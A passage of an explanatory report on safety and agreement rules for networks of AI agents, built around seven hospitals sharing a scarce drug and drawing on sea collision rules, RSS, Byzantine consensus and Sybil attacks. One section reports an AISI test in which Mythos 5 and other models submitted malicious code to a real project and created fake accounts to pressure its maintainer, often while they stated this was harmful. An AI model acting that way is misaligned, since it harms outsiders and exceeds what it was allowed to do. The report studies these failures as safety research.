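The first week has no earlier weeks, so every agent must keep to its share then. That makes the condition true in the second week, and the same reasoning applies to each later week. If all seven agents follow the rule, nobody ever draws too much. But a single breach, even a counting error, releases the other agents from keeping to their shares forever. The hospitals therefore also have to state how an agent may respond to a breach and when the response ends. Sailors and engineers of driverless cars have worked out such rules in detail.

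### The give-way and stand-on vessels

Ships from different countries meet at sea without a common commander. The international collision rules of 1972, which NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules* reproduces, tell each ship what to do. When two power-driven ships are crossing and might collide, the one that has the other on its right must give way. The other is the *stand-on vessel*. Rules 16 and 17 divide the encounter into stages:

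| Situation | Give-way vessel | Stand-on vessel |
|---|---|---|
| The ships might collide | Must take early and substantial action to keep well clear | Must keep its course and speed |
| The give-way vessel is clearly not taking proper action | Must still keep clear | May manoeuvre to avoid the collision by itself |
| The ships are so close that the give-way vessel can't prevent a collision alone | Must still keep clear | Must do whatever will best help to avoid the collision |

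The stand-on vessel has to hold its course at first because two ships that both turn to avoid a collision can turn into each other. For the same reason, a power-driven stand-on vessel that acts in the second stage should, if it can, avoid turning left when the other ship is on its left. The give-way vessel will probably turn right to pass behind it, and the two turns would bring them together.

These duties rest on the assumptions that the other ship's crew is keeping a lookout, knows the rules, can steer and doesn't want a collision. The stand-on vessel relies on these assumptions fully in the first stage and less in each later one. By the third stage, it has to act even though the other ship is at fault, and its action doesn't excuse the other ship.

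Other rules help each crew work out what the other is doing. A change of course should be large enough for the other crew to notice, and crews should avoid a series of small changes. A crew with any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists must assume that it does. A crew unsure whether it is overtaking another ship must assume that it is, and so must keep clear.

The rules don't specify the distance at which "may" becomes "must". Rule 2 also allows a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, and does not excuse a crew that neglects ordinary good seamanship. Experienced officers can apply rules this open-ended, but a program must be given numerical thresholds.

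### A safe following distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) supplies numbers for cars. Its designers at Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start by admitting that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident. A car on a motorway with others on every side can't stop one of them from swerving into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident and that can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They base RSS on five rules:

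1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving in front of them.
3. Never force your way through, even with the right of way.
4. Take extra care wherever something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The last rule resembles the third stage at sea, since a car must avoid an accident even when somebody else is to blame.

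For the first rule, RSS defines a minimum safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction. Let v be the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind needs a response time ρ, during which it might still be accelerating at up to a. After that it brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than B. The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

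or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² and will brake at 4 m/s² or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Then

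d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres

When the gap falls below this distance, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² during the response time, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not start again while the gap is unsafe.

These rules provably prevent collisions. Two cars must come too close before they can collide, and when the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this result for the following-distance rules using a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

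The guarantee depends on the car in front not reversing and not braking harder than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s², the safe distance is about 45 metres, so a car following 40 metres behind might hit it. If engineers assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, the safe distance would rise to about 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set these values because each one determines what drivers may assume about one another.

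RSS also avoids conflicts between duties. A car works out the proper response to each nearby car separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this method would fail if a car also had a duty to speed up when somebody approached quickly from behind, because it might have to accelerate and brake at once. The seven hospitals have the same problem if one rule tells an agent to lend vials to a hospital in an emergency and another tells it to keep three days' stock, so the hospitals should state which duty comes first.

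*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS as a set of obligations and permissions. Drivers are obliged to avoid aggressive driving and permitted to drive assertively, and each society decides where the line between the two falls. Permissions are easy to forget when writing safety rules, but an agent with only obligations will tend to yield to anyone who acts aggressively.

### Rules between rivals

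The collision rules assume that neither crew wants to frighten the other, but American and Soviet crews often did during the Cold War. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement required ships to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic. Ships that were spying had to keep far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance". It was much easier for the two sides to agree on limits like this than to agree to stop spying.

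The agreement also banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. A captain who sees a gun turn towards the ship can't tell a drill from an attack. Hostile intent is hard to define here, as it is in rules of engagement, but two rivals can agree not to send the most alarming signals.

No court enforced these duties, but the two navies met every year to review compliance and discuss recent encounters. The US Navy cites Russian interceptions of American aircraft as an example of what they discussed, so the agreement didn't end risky behaviour. But the agreement lasted. The navies held their annual consultation in May 2021, and twelve NATO members had signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union*. A later US-Soviet agreement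 (United Nations, 1990) added a duty to end incidents caused by dangerous military activities quickly and without threatening or using force.

*Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* reports that the United States insisted that the 1972 agreement contain no rules for encounters between submarines. The agreement also bound only the two countries' armed forces. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that a similar agreement with China would not cover most of the harassment of American ships, which comes from law enforcement vessels, fishing trawlers and small cargo ships. When a rule binds only named parties, each of them can avoid it by acting through somebody else. The seven hospitals should therefore agree that each hospital is answerable for its sub-agents and for any broker that buys the drug on its behalf.

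### When others exploit caution

An agent that always avoids collisions is easy to exploit, and caution adopted against a few reckless opponents can make everyone else more aggressive. In Ganzfried's version of Chicken, a driver who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the other will go straight regardless should always swerve. If the other driver knows this, even a sensible one does best by going straight, which scores 1 instead of 0.

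Suppose a car is following another at the safe distance of about 40 metres, and a third car cuts in 15 metres ahead of it. Under RSS, the third driver may be at fault for cutting in recklessly, but the car behind still has to drop back about 25 metres, which delays it by 1.25 seconds at 20 metres per second. The driver who cuts in gains a place in the queue at almost no risk, and if many drivers learn to do this, the cautious car will keep falling back.

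The evidence at sea comes mostly from individual cases. gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* reports that in December 2013 the American cruiser USS Cowpens had to manoeuvre out of the way of a Chinese warship in the South China Sea. The cruiser avoided a collision but ceded the area to the Chinese ship. One case can't show how often crews gain by holding their course, and a crew may do so out of confusion rather than calculation. The evidence for AI systems is more direct. Steinberg and Gal showed in simulation that false safety alerts can make robots halt.

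One response is to assume a less severe worst case. RSS does this by setting a limit on how hard the car in front is assumed to brake, which allows a shorter following distance. The shorter gap leaves less room for others to cut in, but the car will crash if the one in front brakes harder than the limit. This trade is reasonable when most drivers are just impatient, but not when an attacker has read the specification and will deliberately brake at 10 m/s².

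The collision rules deal with bullying better by giving the cautious party a right as well as a duty. A stand-on vessel holds its course when another ship approaches, and everybody knows it is supposed to. It has to get out of the way only at the last stage, and even then the other ship remains at fault. This makes bullying riskier, although a crew prepared to wait until the last moment can still force the stand-on vessel to yield.

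Another response to an aggressive agent is to yield now and penalize it later. An agent can avoid a crash this way without conceding the benefit. The US statute on the Coast Guard's website, for instance, provides civil penalties for breaking the collision rules. Between rivals, the only penalty may be an uncomfortable discussion at an annual meeting. After the Cowpens incident, China, the United States and other Pacific countries signed a non-binding code that covers safe speeds and distances and the language ships use to communicate. American officers told MarineLink, in effect, that such agreements had helped prevent further incidents as severe. This is modest evidence that rules without penalties can work, since it is one side's opinion and covers a short period.

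The designers could also keep the agent's exact thresholds secret. This would make the agent harder to exploit, but others need to predict what it will do, and an attacker can find a threshold by repeated testing. It makes sense to publish the duties and keep secret only the details that nobody needs in order to cooperate, such as how much emergency stock a hospital holds.

The seven hospitals could combine these replies. Suppose one agent draws 14 vials instead of 10. Each of the others then follows these steps:

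1. It keeps to its own 10 vials and asks the agent that overdrew for an explanation.
2. If it has no satisfactory answer within a day, it may refuse to lend that hospital vials until the hospital has returned the extra four. It tells all the others what it is doing and why.
3. If one of its own patients would otherwise miss a dose within 12 hours, it must look for vials elsewhere, no matter who caused the shortage.

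The announcement in the second step has the same purpose as a large, visible turn at sea. Without it, a third hospital might mistake the refusal for a new breach and retaliate, and a counting error could lead to a feud among all seven. The refusal ends once the vials come back, so a mistake does little harm. The hospitals still have to agree on what happened and enforce the penalty, which requires reliable identities and some form of voting or payment.

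### Measuring the agent instead of the game

Written rules do little if agents don't follow them, so the hospitals need to know how their agents behave towards peers. Researchers have often tested this with textbook games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up better off if neither betrays than if both do. In the Tragedy of the Commons, people who share a resource each take a little too much and ruin it.

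*Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, presented at ICLR 2026, argues that such toy experiments can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. A language model has probably read thousands of discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and may recognise it however it is presented. A model may also cooperate only because it hasn't noticed that it could gain by cheating, and a more capable successor would notice.

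The paper proposes to measure properties of the agents themselves, and to study separately how each property affects what happens when agents meet. Some properties are visible when an agent is alone, while others appear only in relation to other agents. For the hospitals, useful tests might include:

- **Keeping costly promises:** the agent promises a neighbour five vials, and then its own stock falls. Does it deliver them, or at least give warning in time?
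- **Resistance to exploitation:** a partner declares a new emergency every day for 100 days. How many vials does it get?
- **Proportion:** another agent overdraws by two vials. Does the response stay within the agreed limit?
- **Stability as a group:** testers introduce one counting error into a network of seven agents. Do they return to normal, and how long does it take?

Testers can run the first three with a scripted partner, but the fourth needs a whole group. A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good outcome. For example, a forgiving agent may prevent a feud among honest hospitals but lose its stock to a dishonest one. The proposal therefore still needs simulations to find out which combinations of properties work. Its advantage is that testers know what they are looking for and can test one property in many settings instead of relying on a single famous game.

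### Duties to people outside the arrangement

An agreement among seven hospitals doesn't protect an eighth. Agents also affect people who haven't agreed to anything and may not know the agents exist. The traffic rules protect some of these people. A ship turning to avoid another should not create a dangerous encounter with a third, and a car must not avoid one accident by causing another.

An incident in July 2026 shows why AI agents need explicit duties of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and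 organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attack failed.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. In October, the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether correcting this belief would have stopped the attack. To the summary of earlier work that the model would rely on just before it submitted the code, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, with a simulator answering its requests so that nobody could be harmed.

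The added information did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. But after about four edits, when asked directly, it began to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably engaged in *motivated reasoning*, interpreting the evidence in a way that let it continue the task. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file. In separate incidents, Anthropic found a similar tendency to disregard signs of being on the real internet, along with a willingness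 to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

Several models behaved this way. In a second experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in at most 1% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The newer Claude models look much safer, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. All the scenarios were hacking challenges, so a purchasing agent may behave differently.

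Mythos 5 would have scored well on a questionnaire about respecting outsiders, even though its actions did not match its answers. Testers therefore have to observe what an agent does late in a long and frustrating task, when the permitted methods have failed.

The experiment also suggests writing the duty as an explicit prohibition. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, although it had earlier ignored facts from which it could have worked out the prohibition. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. That is far too high for the hospitals to rely on the wording alone, so a program outside the model should also block attacks.

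The duty also shouldn't depend on whether the agent believes an outsider is real. At sea, a crew in doubt must assume there is a danger, but Mythos 5 tended to carry on when it was in doubt. The hospitals' agents should treat every person and system they meet as real. An agent that runs short of vials may ask a community pharmacy for some, but it may not place fake orders to tie up the pharmacy's stock, even if it has concluded that the pharmacy is part of a test.

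## Agreement, identity and incentives where nobody is in charge

The seven hospitals can't respond to one that overdraws until they agree on how much it drew. With no commander to declare one record correct, they need a *protocol*, a fixed procedure for exchanging messages, that leads all the honest agents to the same answer. They also have to know that each name in the group belongs to a separate hospital, and every hospital must have a reason to report its needs truthfully.

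### Two liars among seven

Suppose the agents must choose between two plans for sharing this week's vials. Up to f of the n agents are Byzantine, so they may tell one agent that they support the first plan and another that they support the second. Messages can be delayed, with no known limit.

An agent can't wait to hear from everybody, because f agents may never answer. It has to decide after hearing from n − f. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. If all the shared members were liars, they could back one plan in the first group and the other plan in the second, and honest agents would adopt different plans. The overlap must therefore contain at least f + 1 agents:

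n − 2f ≥ f + 1, which means n ≥ 3f + 1

With seven agents and two liars, a plan needs five votes. Any two groups of five share at least three agents, so at least one of the three is honest, and an honest agent won't vote for both plans. With six agents and two liars, the agents can count on only four votes, and two groups of four might share only the liars.

This argument covers one way of voting. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, explains why no other protocol does better. Take three hospitals, A, B and C, one of which may be Byzantine, and compare three cases:

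1. A and B want the first plan, and C has crashed. A and B must go ahead without C, and they choose the first plan.
2. B and C want the second plan, and A has crashed. B and C choose the second plan.
3. A wants the first plan and C wants the second, but their messages to each other are late. B is Byzantine and tells each of them that it agrees.

A cannot distinguish the third case from the first, so A chooses the first plan, and C cannot distinguish the third case from the second, so C chooses the second plan. The same proof works if A, B and C are groups of up to f agents each, which rules out every protocol for 3f agents or fewer.

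*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer) showed that 3f + 1 agents are enough. Its protocols try again if no plan wins, and once an honest agent has adopted a plan, no other plan can win. Late messages never cause conflicting decisions, but the agents are certain to reach a decision only if messages eventually start arriving within some time limit. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented a protocol of this kind that was fast enough for everyday use.

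No protocol can check the assumption that at most two hospitals lie. As with the 12 suppliers, the most likely weak point is a software company that several hospitals use.

### What signatures and deadlines change

Suppose A tells B that it needs 20 vials, and C tells B that A asked for 40. Either A gave B and C different numbers or C is lying about A, and B can't tell which. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages, three parties can't guarantee agreement if one of them may be lying, even if every message arrives. If A has to sign its claims, C can't forge one. If A signs two different claims, B and C can compare them and catch A.

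They can do this only if they have time to compare. In the third case above, B could sign both of its statements, and A and C would discover the contradiction after they had acted. Signatures therefore raise the number of liars that a group can tolerate only when the agents know the longest time a message can take. For seven hospitals, the limits are:

| | No known limit on delay | Known limit on delay |
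|---|---|---|
| Unsigned messages | 2 liars | 2 liars |
| Signed messages | 2 liars | 3 liars in a vote, or any number when the agents only need to agree on what one hospital claimed |

The last entry is useful because the hospitals don't have to vote on a plan. If every honest agent holds the same list of seven claims and applies the same formula, they all calculate the same shares.

For a weekly division, a limit of one working day on message delays is plausible, since staff can telephone. But if the hospitals relied on that limit, an attacker who delayed messages beyond it could make honest agents disagree. Under the five-vote rule, the same attacker could only delay the decision. The hospitals should probably keep the five-vote rule and accept the lower tolerance, with a standing arrangement for urgent doses when a decision is delayed.

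### One hospital with several names

Counting votes works only if each voter is a separate party. In a *Sybil attack*, one party registers many names and votes with all of them. If the hospitals let anyone join, a dishonest hospital needs only two extra names to exceed the group's fault tolerance. The group would then have nine members and could tolerate at most two Byzantine ones, but the dishonest hospital would control three.

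Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all parties having equal resources. The direct fix is for a trusted body to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that this body must ensure each party gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for doing so. Signatures don't solve the problem, because a single party, such as a hospital, can create as many signing keys as it likes.

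The seven hospitals are in a better position than most groups because a health authority already licenses them, so they can admit one agent per licence. This brings back a central authority, but only to decide who counts as a hospital.

The other repair is to charge a fee for each name, or require a deposit that its owner loses for cheating. This deters an attacker only if the cost exceeds what they can gain from an extra name. It also favours rich parties, and a deposit large enough to stop a criminal group might keep out a small rural hospital.

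### Why agreement doesn't make reports true

An agreement protocol ensures that all honest agents record the same claim from hospital A, but the claim can still be false. Suppose 100 vials are available this week and only three hospitals need any: A needs 20, B needs 40 and C needs 60.

*Proportional sharing* divides the vials in proportion to the claims. Everyone gets about 83% of what they need, which seems fair, but A can get more by claiming 30. The *uniform rule* gives each hospital its claim or a ceiling, whichever is lower. The ceiling, here 40, is the number that uses up the supply.

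| Hospital | Real need | Proportional, all honest | Proportional, A claims 30 | Uniform, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 33.3 | 30.8 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 40 |

Under the uniform rule, C gains nothing by claiming 90, because it would still receive 40. If it claimed less than 40, it would get less. A and B already receive exactly what they need. No hospital therefore benefits from lying, provided that each wants its real need met and has no use for more.

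That assumption is doubtful for a scarce drug. If A claims 30 under the uniform rule, it receives 30, and B and C drop to 35 each. A has no reason to do this if the spare vials are worthless to it, but it does if it can store them for next week or sell them.

The hospitals can try to make spare vials worthless by deducting unused stock from the next week's share. This requires true stock reports, so somebody has to compare claims with patient records. Suppose ten extra vials are worth 1,000 euros to A and auditors check one claim in ten. If A keeps the vials even if caught, the fine must exceed 10,000 euros for lying to lose money on average. Even then, a hospital that fears for its own patients may lie.

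The uniform rule has two other weaknesses. It places the whole shortage on C, even if C's patients are the sickest. A hospital can also gain by registering under extra names. If C registers as two hospitals that need 30 vials each, the ceiling falls to 26.7, so C collects 53.3 vials in total and B drops to 26.7. Proportional sharing gives C the same 50 vials under one name or two. The hospitals therefore need reliable identities before they adopt the uniform rule.

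### What agent networks offer so far

Several projects are building parts of this machinery for agents in general. The most widely used is Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents from different companies, which Google launched in April 2025. An agent publishes an *agent card* that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to send it work. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard and that companies run it in production in finance, supply chains and mobile phones.

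Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a signature protects a card from alteration but does not establish whether the organisation that signed it is trustworthy. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so the receiving agent has to check whose key signed the card. A2A has no standard registry of agents and leaves payment to other protocols. The seven hospitals could use A2A to exchange claims and votes, but would have to supply their own membership list, voting protocol and sharing rule.

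*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a way for agents to assess unfamiliar agents. It uses three public registries on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain without a central owner. One registry lists identities, another collects reviews, and the third records independent checks of an agent's work.

The first two registries have been running since early 2026, and the results are poor. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file that declared a service. The researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as probable Sybils. Without those reviewers' ratings, most rated agents on two of the blockchains had no valid reviews left. The researchers found no working deployment of the third registry.

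The median cost of faking a reputation was less than six US cents. The contract stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can rate them from a new address. Reviewers can also enter almost any number, so one extreme review can outweigh all the others. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

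According to Ethereum's text of the standard, Sybil attacks can inflate reputations, and other services are expected to filter the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for rating reviewers didn't yet exist. Their results fit Douceur's argument about open registration but apply less to closed groups. For example, seven licensed hospitals that accept reviews only from one another would avoid most of these problems.

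*Verifiable receipts* are at an earlier stage. *Agent-OSI* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a seller sign a quotation tied to one request, so that nobody can reuse the proof of payment for another. A program can hold the buyer's money in escrow and release it when the seller supplies agreed evidence of delivery, acting as the mediator that a fair exchange needs. The team built a prototype in which one agent pays another to generate an image. Keeping negotiation and delivery off the blockchain reduced the cost of settling each purchase by about 51%, compared with a version that put more of the process on it.

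Releasing a picture file on payment is easier than checking a box of vials. A receipt can prove that one hospital promised five vials to another, but not that the vials stayed cold on the way. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out more generally that a blockchain can't determine whether the information people put into it is true.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose giving agents a separate reputation for each subject, so that an agent can't earn trust through small favours in one field and use it to commit fraud in another. They tested this only in simulation. They measured the overhead of checking identities in a prototype. Their plan for language models to write and revise the rules of cooperation is still a design.

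### Who can change the rules

Even when nobody is in charge of a network, someone writes its rules. The A2A project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* describes a steering committee with eight seats, each held by a company, including Microsoft, Cisco and Salesforce. According to the project's documentation, official extensions to the standard need a majority of the members present, and half the members make a quorum, so three companies could approve an extension if only four attended. Organisations that only use the standard have no vote, although changes can affect them badly. For example, version 1.0 changed the message format so much that software written for the previous version couldn't read it without a compatibility mode.

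Somebody may be able to replace the program that manages a blockchain project's records, even though such projects often stress that nobody can delete the records themselves. The code Mantlescan publishes for the ERC-8004 identity registry on the Mantle blockchain is of a replaceable kind. Anyone who relies on such a registry should find out who can replace the code and how much notice they must give.

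If any five of the seven hospitals can vote to change any rule, five honest hospitals could vote to give the other two nothing, because the five-vote rule protects honest agents from liars but doesn't protect a minority. Requiring all seven votes to change the sharing formula would let one hostile hospital block every improvement. A reasonable compromise is to let five votes change the formula after three months' notice, and to let any hospital withdraw its own contribution before the change takes effect.

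### Who judges disputes

Suppose hospital A sends five vials to hospital B, and B complains that they arrived warm. A blockchain can preserve both hospitals' statements, but somebody has to judge the dispute. De Rossi and colleagues allow the judge to be one trusted agent, a committee or a service that risks a deposit, and they leave penalties to whoever runs the checks. Xu and colleagues say that escrow needs deadlines, a list of acceptable evidence and an arbitrator, but don't specify who the arbitrator should be.

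The other five hospitals could vote. With at most two liars in the group, at least three of the five are honest and can outvote the rest. But even honest hospitals have an interest in the result if a guilty hospital's vials return to the common pool, because all five then gain from a guilty verdict. The hospitals would do better to name an outside pharmacist as judge in advance and agree on the evidence, such as the carrier's temperature log.

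### When nobody can order a stop

Suppose a faulty update makes the sharing program count one hospital's claim twice. Each hospital can stop its own agent and withhold the vials in its store, but none can stop the other six agents. If the program runs on a blockchain and its designers included no off switch, it may keep running after everyone has noticed the mistake.

The hospitals therefore have to build a stop into the protocol before they need it. Three votes could pause all shipments and five could restart them. With at most two liars, any group of three includes an honest hospital, so the liars can't cause a pause alone. Three hospitals can also pause shipments when the other four can't be reached.

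An attacker might block the votes for a pause. To guard against this, permission to ship can expire every day unless five hospitals renew it, much like the time limits OpenAI sets for sub-agents. The attacker could then stop shipments by blocking the renewals, and a slow reply from one honest hospital could have the same effect if both liars stayed silent. Staff therefore need a way to arrange urgent shipments of doses by telephone while the agents are paused.

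### The case for a central operator

Seven hospitals in one country may not need all this, because they could appoint their health authority to run the scheme. It could inspect patient records, send vials to the sickest patients, correct a mistake in minutes and halt every shipment with one order. The hospitals already depend on the authority to certify which institutions are hospitals, so they would still rely on a central body even if it didn't run the scheme.

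The main objection to a central operator is that one error, bribe or break-in there would affect all seven hospitals. Xu and colleagues add that agents which depend on one platform for identity, messages and payments can't easily leave it. Zhang and colleagues mention bottlenecks and the difficulty of handling everyone's data in one place. These objections are strongest in open networks of strangers, where no operator is acceptable to everyone.

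The hospitals can reduce the risk while keeping the operator. If the operator publishes the signed claims and the formula, each agent can recalculate the shares and object to a wrong one. The operator should be unable to take vials from a hospital's own store, and five hospitals should be able to replace it. Hospitals in countries whose governments distrust one another might find no operator they could all accept, and the voting protocols would then be worth using.

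## Checking that properties survive when systems are combined

The seven hospitals could test every agent thoroughly before connecting it to the others and still end up with an unsafe network. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) explains that software engineers have long studied this problem as *feature interaction*, in which components that each passed their own checks behave badly together.

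### Safe agents, unsafe pairs

Suppose one of the purchasing agent's sub-agents can read suppliers' confidential prices but can't write to anyone outside the hospital. Another can write to suppliers but can't see the prices. Neither can leak a price alone, but together they can if they're able to message each other.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The proof uses three capabilities, one of which is forbidden and becomes available only to somebody who holds the other two. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, and offers a way to check for them. The designers list the smallest sets of capabilities that lead to something forbidden, then check whether the agents jointly hold any of those sets. Compiling the list can take very long for a large system, but each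 later check is quick. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once, although most such steps are presumably harmless.

A single message can also make a safe agent dangerous. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider senders, which only send a number, and receivers, which run a dangerous program only if they receive a particular number. Each is safe alone. A sender of 1 is safe with a receiver that waits for 2, and a sender of 2 is safe with a receiver that waits for 1. A list of approved agents that allowed every safe pair would have to include all four, so it would also allow the sender of 1 to meet the receiver that waits for 1, which would then run the dangerous program.

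No such list can allow exactly the safe pairs. A cautious certifier can still reject any agent that some message would cause to behave unsafely, but this also bans some harmless combinations.

Franco and Gershenson also show that agents can split a dangerous program into parts that look harmless separately. A monitor that reads both agents' records could put the parts together, but the agents may belong to organisations that don't share them. Checking the whole network directly soon becomes impractical as it grows. If each of seven agents can be in 1,000 states, the network can be in 1,000⁷, or 10²¹, states.

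### Contracts between neighbours

Engineers try to avoid that search with *assume-guarantee contracts*. Each part guarantees something provided that its surroundings meet a stated assumption. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. It assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantees that no refund exceeds the authorised limit. If A is the set of behaviours that meet the assumption and G the set that meet the guarantee, a part M fulfils its contract when

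behaviours(M) ⊆ G ∪ (everything outside A)

In other words, whenever the assumption holds, so does the guarantee. The hospital could write these contracts for its payments:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Account list | Only the finance officer or the deputy can change it | It contains only confirmed accounts |
| Payment program | The list contains only confirmed accounts | It signs only instructions that name an account on the list |
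| Bank | Only the payment program can produce a valid signature | Money goes only to the account in a signed instruction |

Together, the contracts ensure that money goes only to confirmed accounts. If the hospital replaces the payment program, it only has to check the new program against one row of the table.

Contracts can also cover parts that sometimes fail. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot with three layers of checks. One compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the home's policies, another checks conditions in the building, and the last controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each layer breaks its contract in at most 1% of runs, all three contracts hold in at least 97% of runs, even if the failures are related.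 This lower bound weakens as parts are added and reaches 0% with 100 such parts.

Bensalem and colleagues call the extension to several agents the most important unfinished work in the field. Dantas and colleagues recommend contracts between agents but found no study with a general method for arbitrary agent networks.

### Circles and dishonest neighbours

A dishonest party can defeat a chain of contracts even if everyone else keeps theirs. Suppose the company that hosts the hospital's account list secretly adds a thief's account. The payment program still signs only instructions that name a listed account, and the bank still follows them, so both keep their guarantees while the hospital's money goes to the thief.

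The hospital can remove this weakness by having the finance officer sign each entry and the payment program check the signature, which replaces an assumption about the host with a test. When no test is possible, a part should have a second guarantee that doesn't depend on its neighbours, such as the limit of 5,000 euros per order. The assumption can also allow for some dishonesty, as in the hospitals' voting rule, which needs only five of the seven agents to be honest.

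Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle, which lets all the parties cheat at once without breaking them. The hospitals' sharing rule avoids this by making each week's duty depend only on earlier weeks, so whoever cheats first breaks their contract.

This method works for safety properties, because somebody must break them at a particular moment, but it doesn't work for liveness properties. Suppose hospital A promises to send vials eventually if B eventually pays, and B promises to pay eventually if A eventually sends them. If both wait forever, neither has broken its promise. One of them needs a duty that doesn't depend on the other, such as B paying a deposit within a day.

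### Secrets that leak only in combination

A combined system can break a rule about information even when each of its parts obeys that rule. Suppose a supplier charges 400 cents for a box of gloves, and the hospital wants to hide this price from competitors. One program adds a secret random number from 0 to 999 to the price, subtracts 1,000 if the total reaches 1,000, and publishes the result. If the random number is 750, it publishes 150. This result reveals nothing about the price, because every price from 0 to 999 cents is equally likely to produce 150.

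Another program publishes the random numbers it used that day so that auditors can check them. It never receives a price, so it can't leak one by itself. But a competitor who reads both programs' outputs can subtract the random number, 750, from the masked price, 150, then add 1,000 to get the real price, 400.

Each program meets a form of noninterference for the price, but the first relies on the random number staying secret, and the second program's contract doesn't include that requirement. The hospital has to label the random number as secret too, in every program that handles it.

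### What cryptographers can promise

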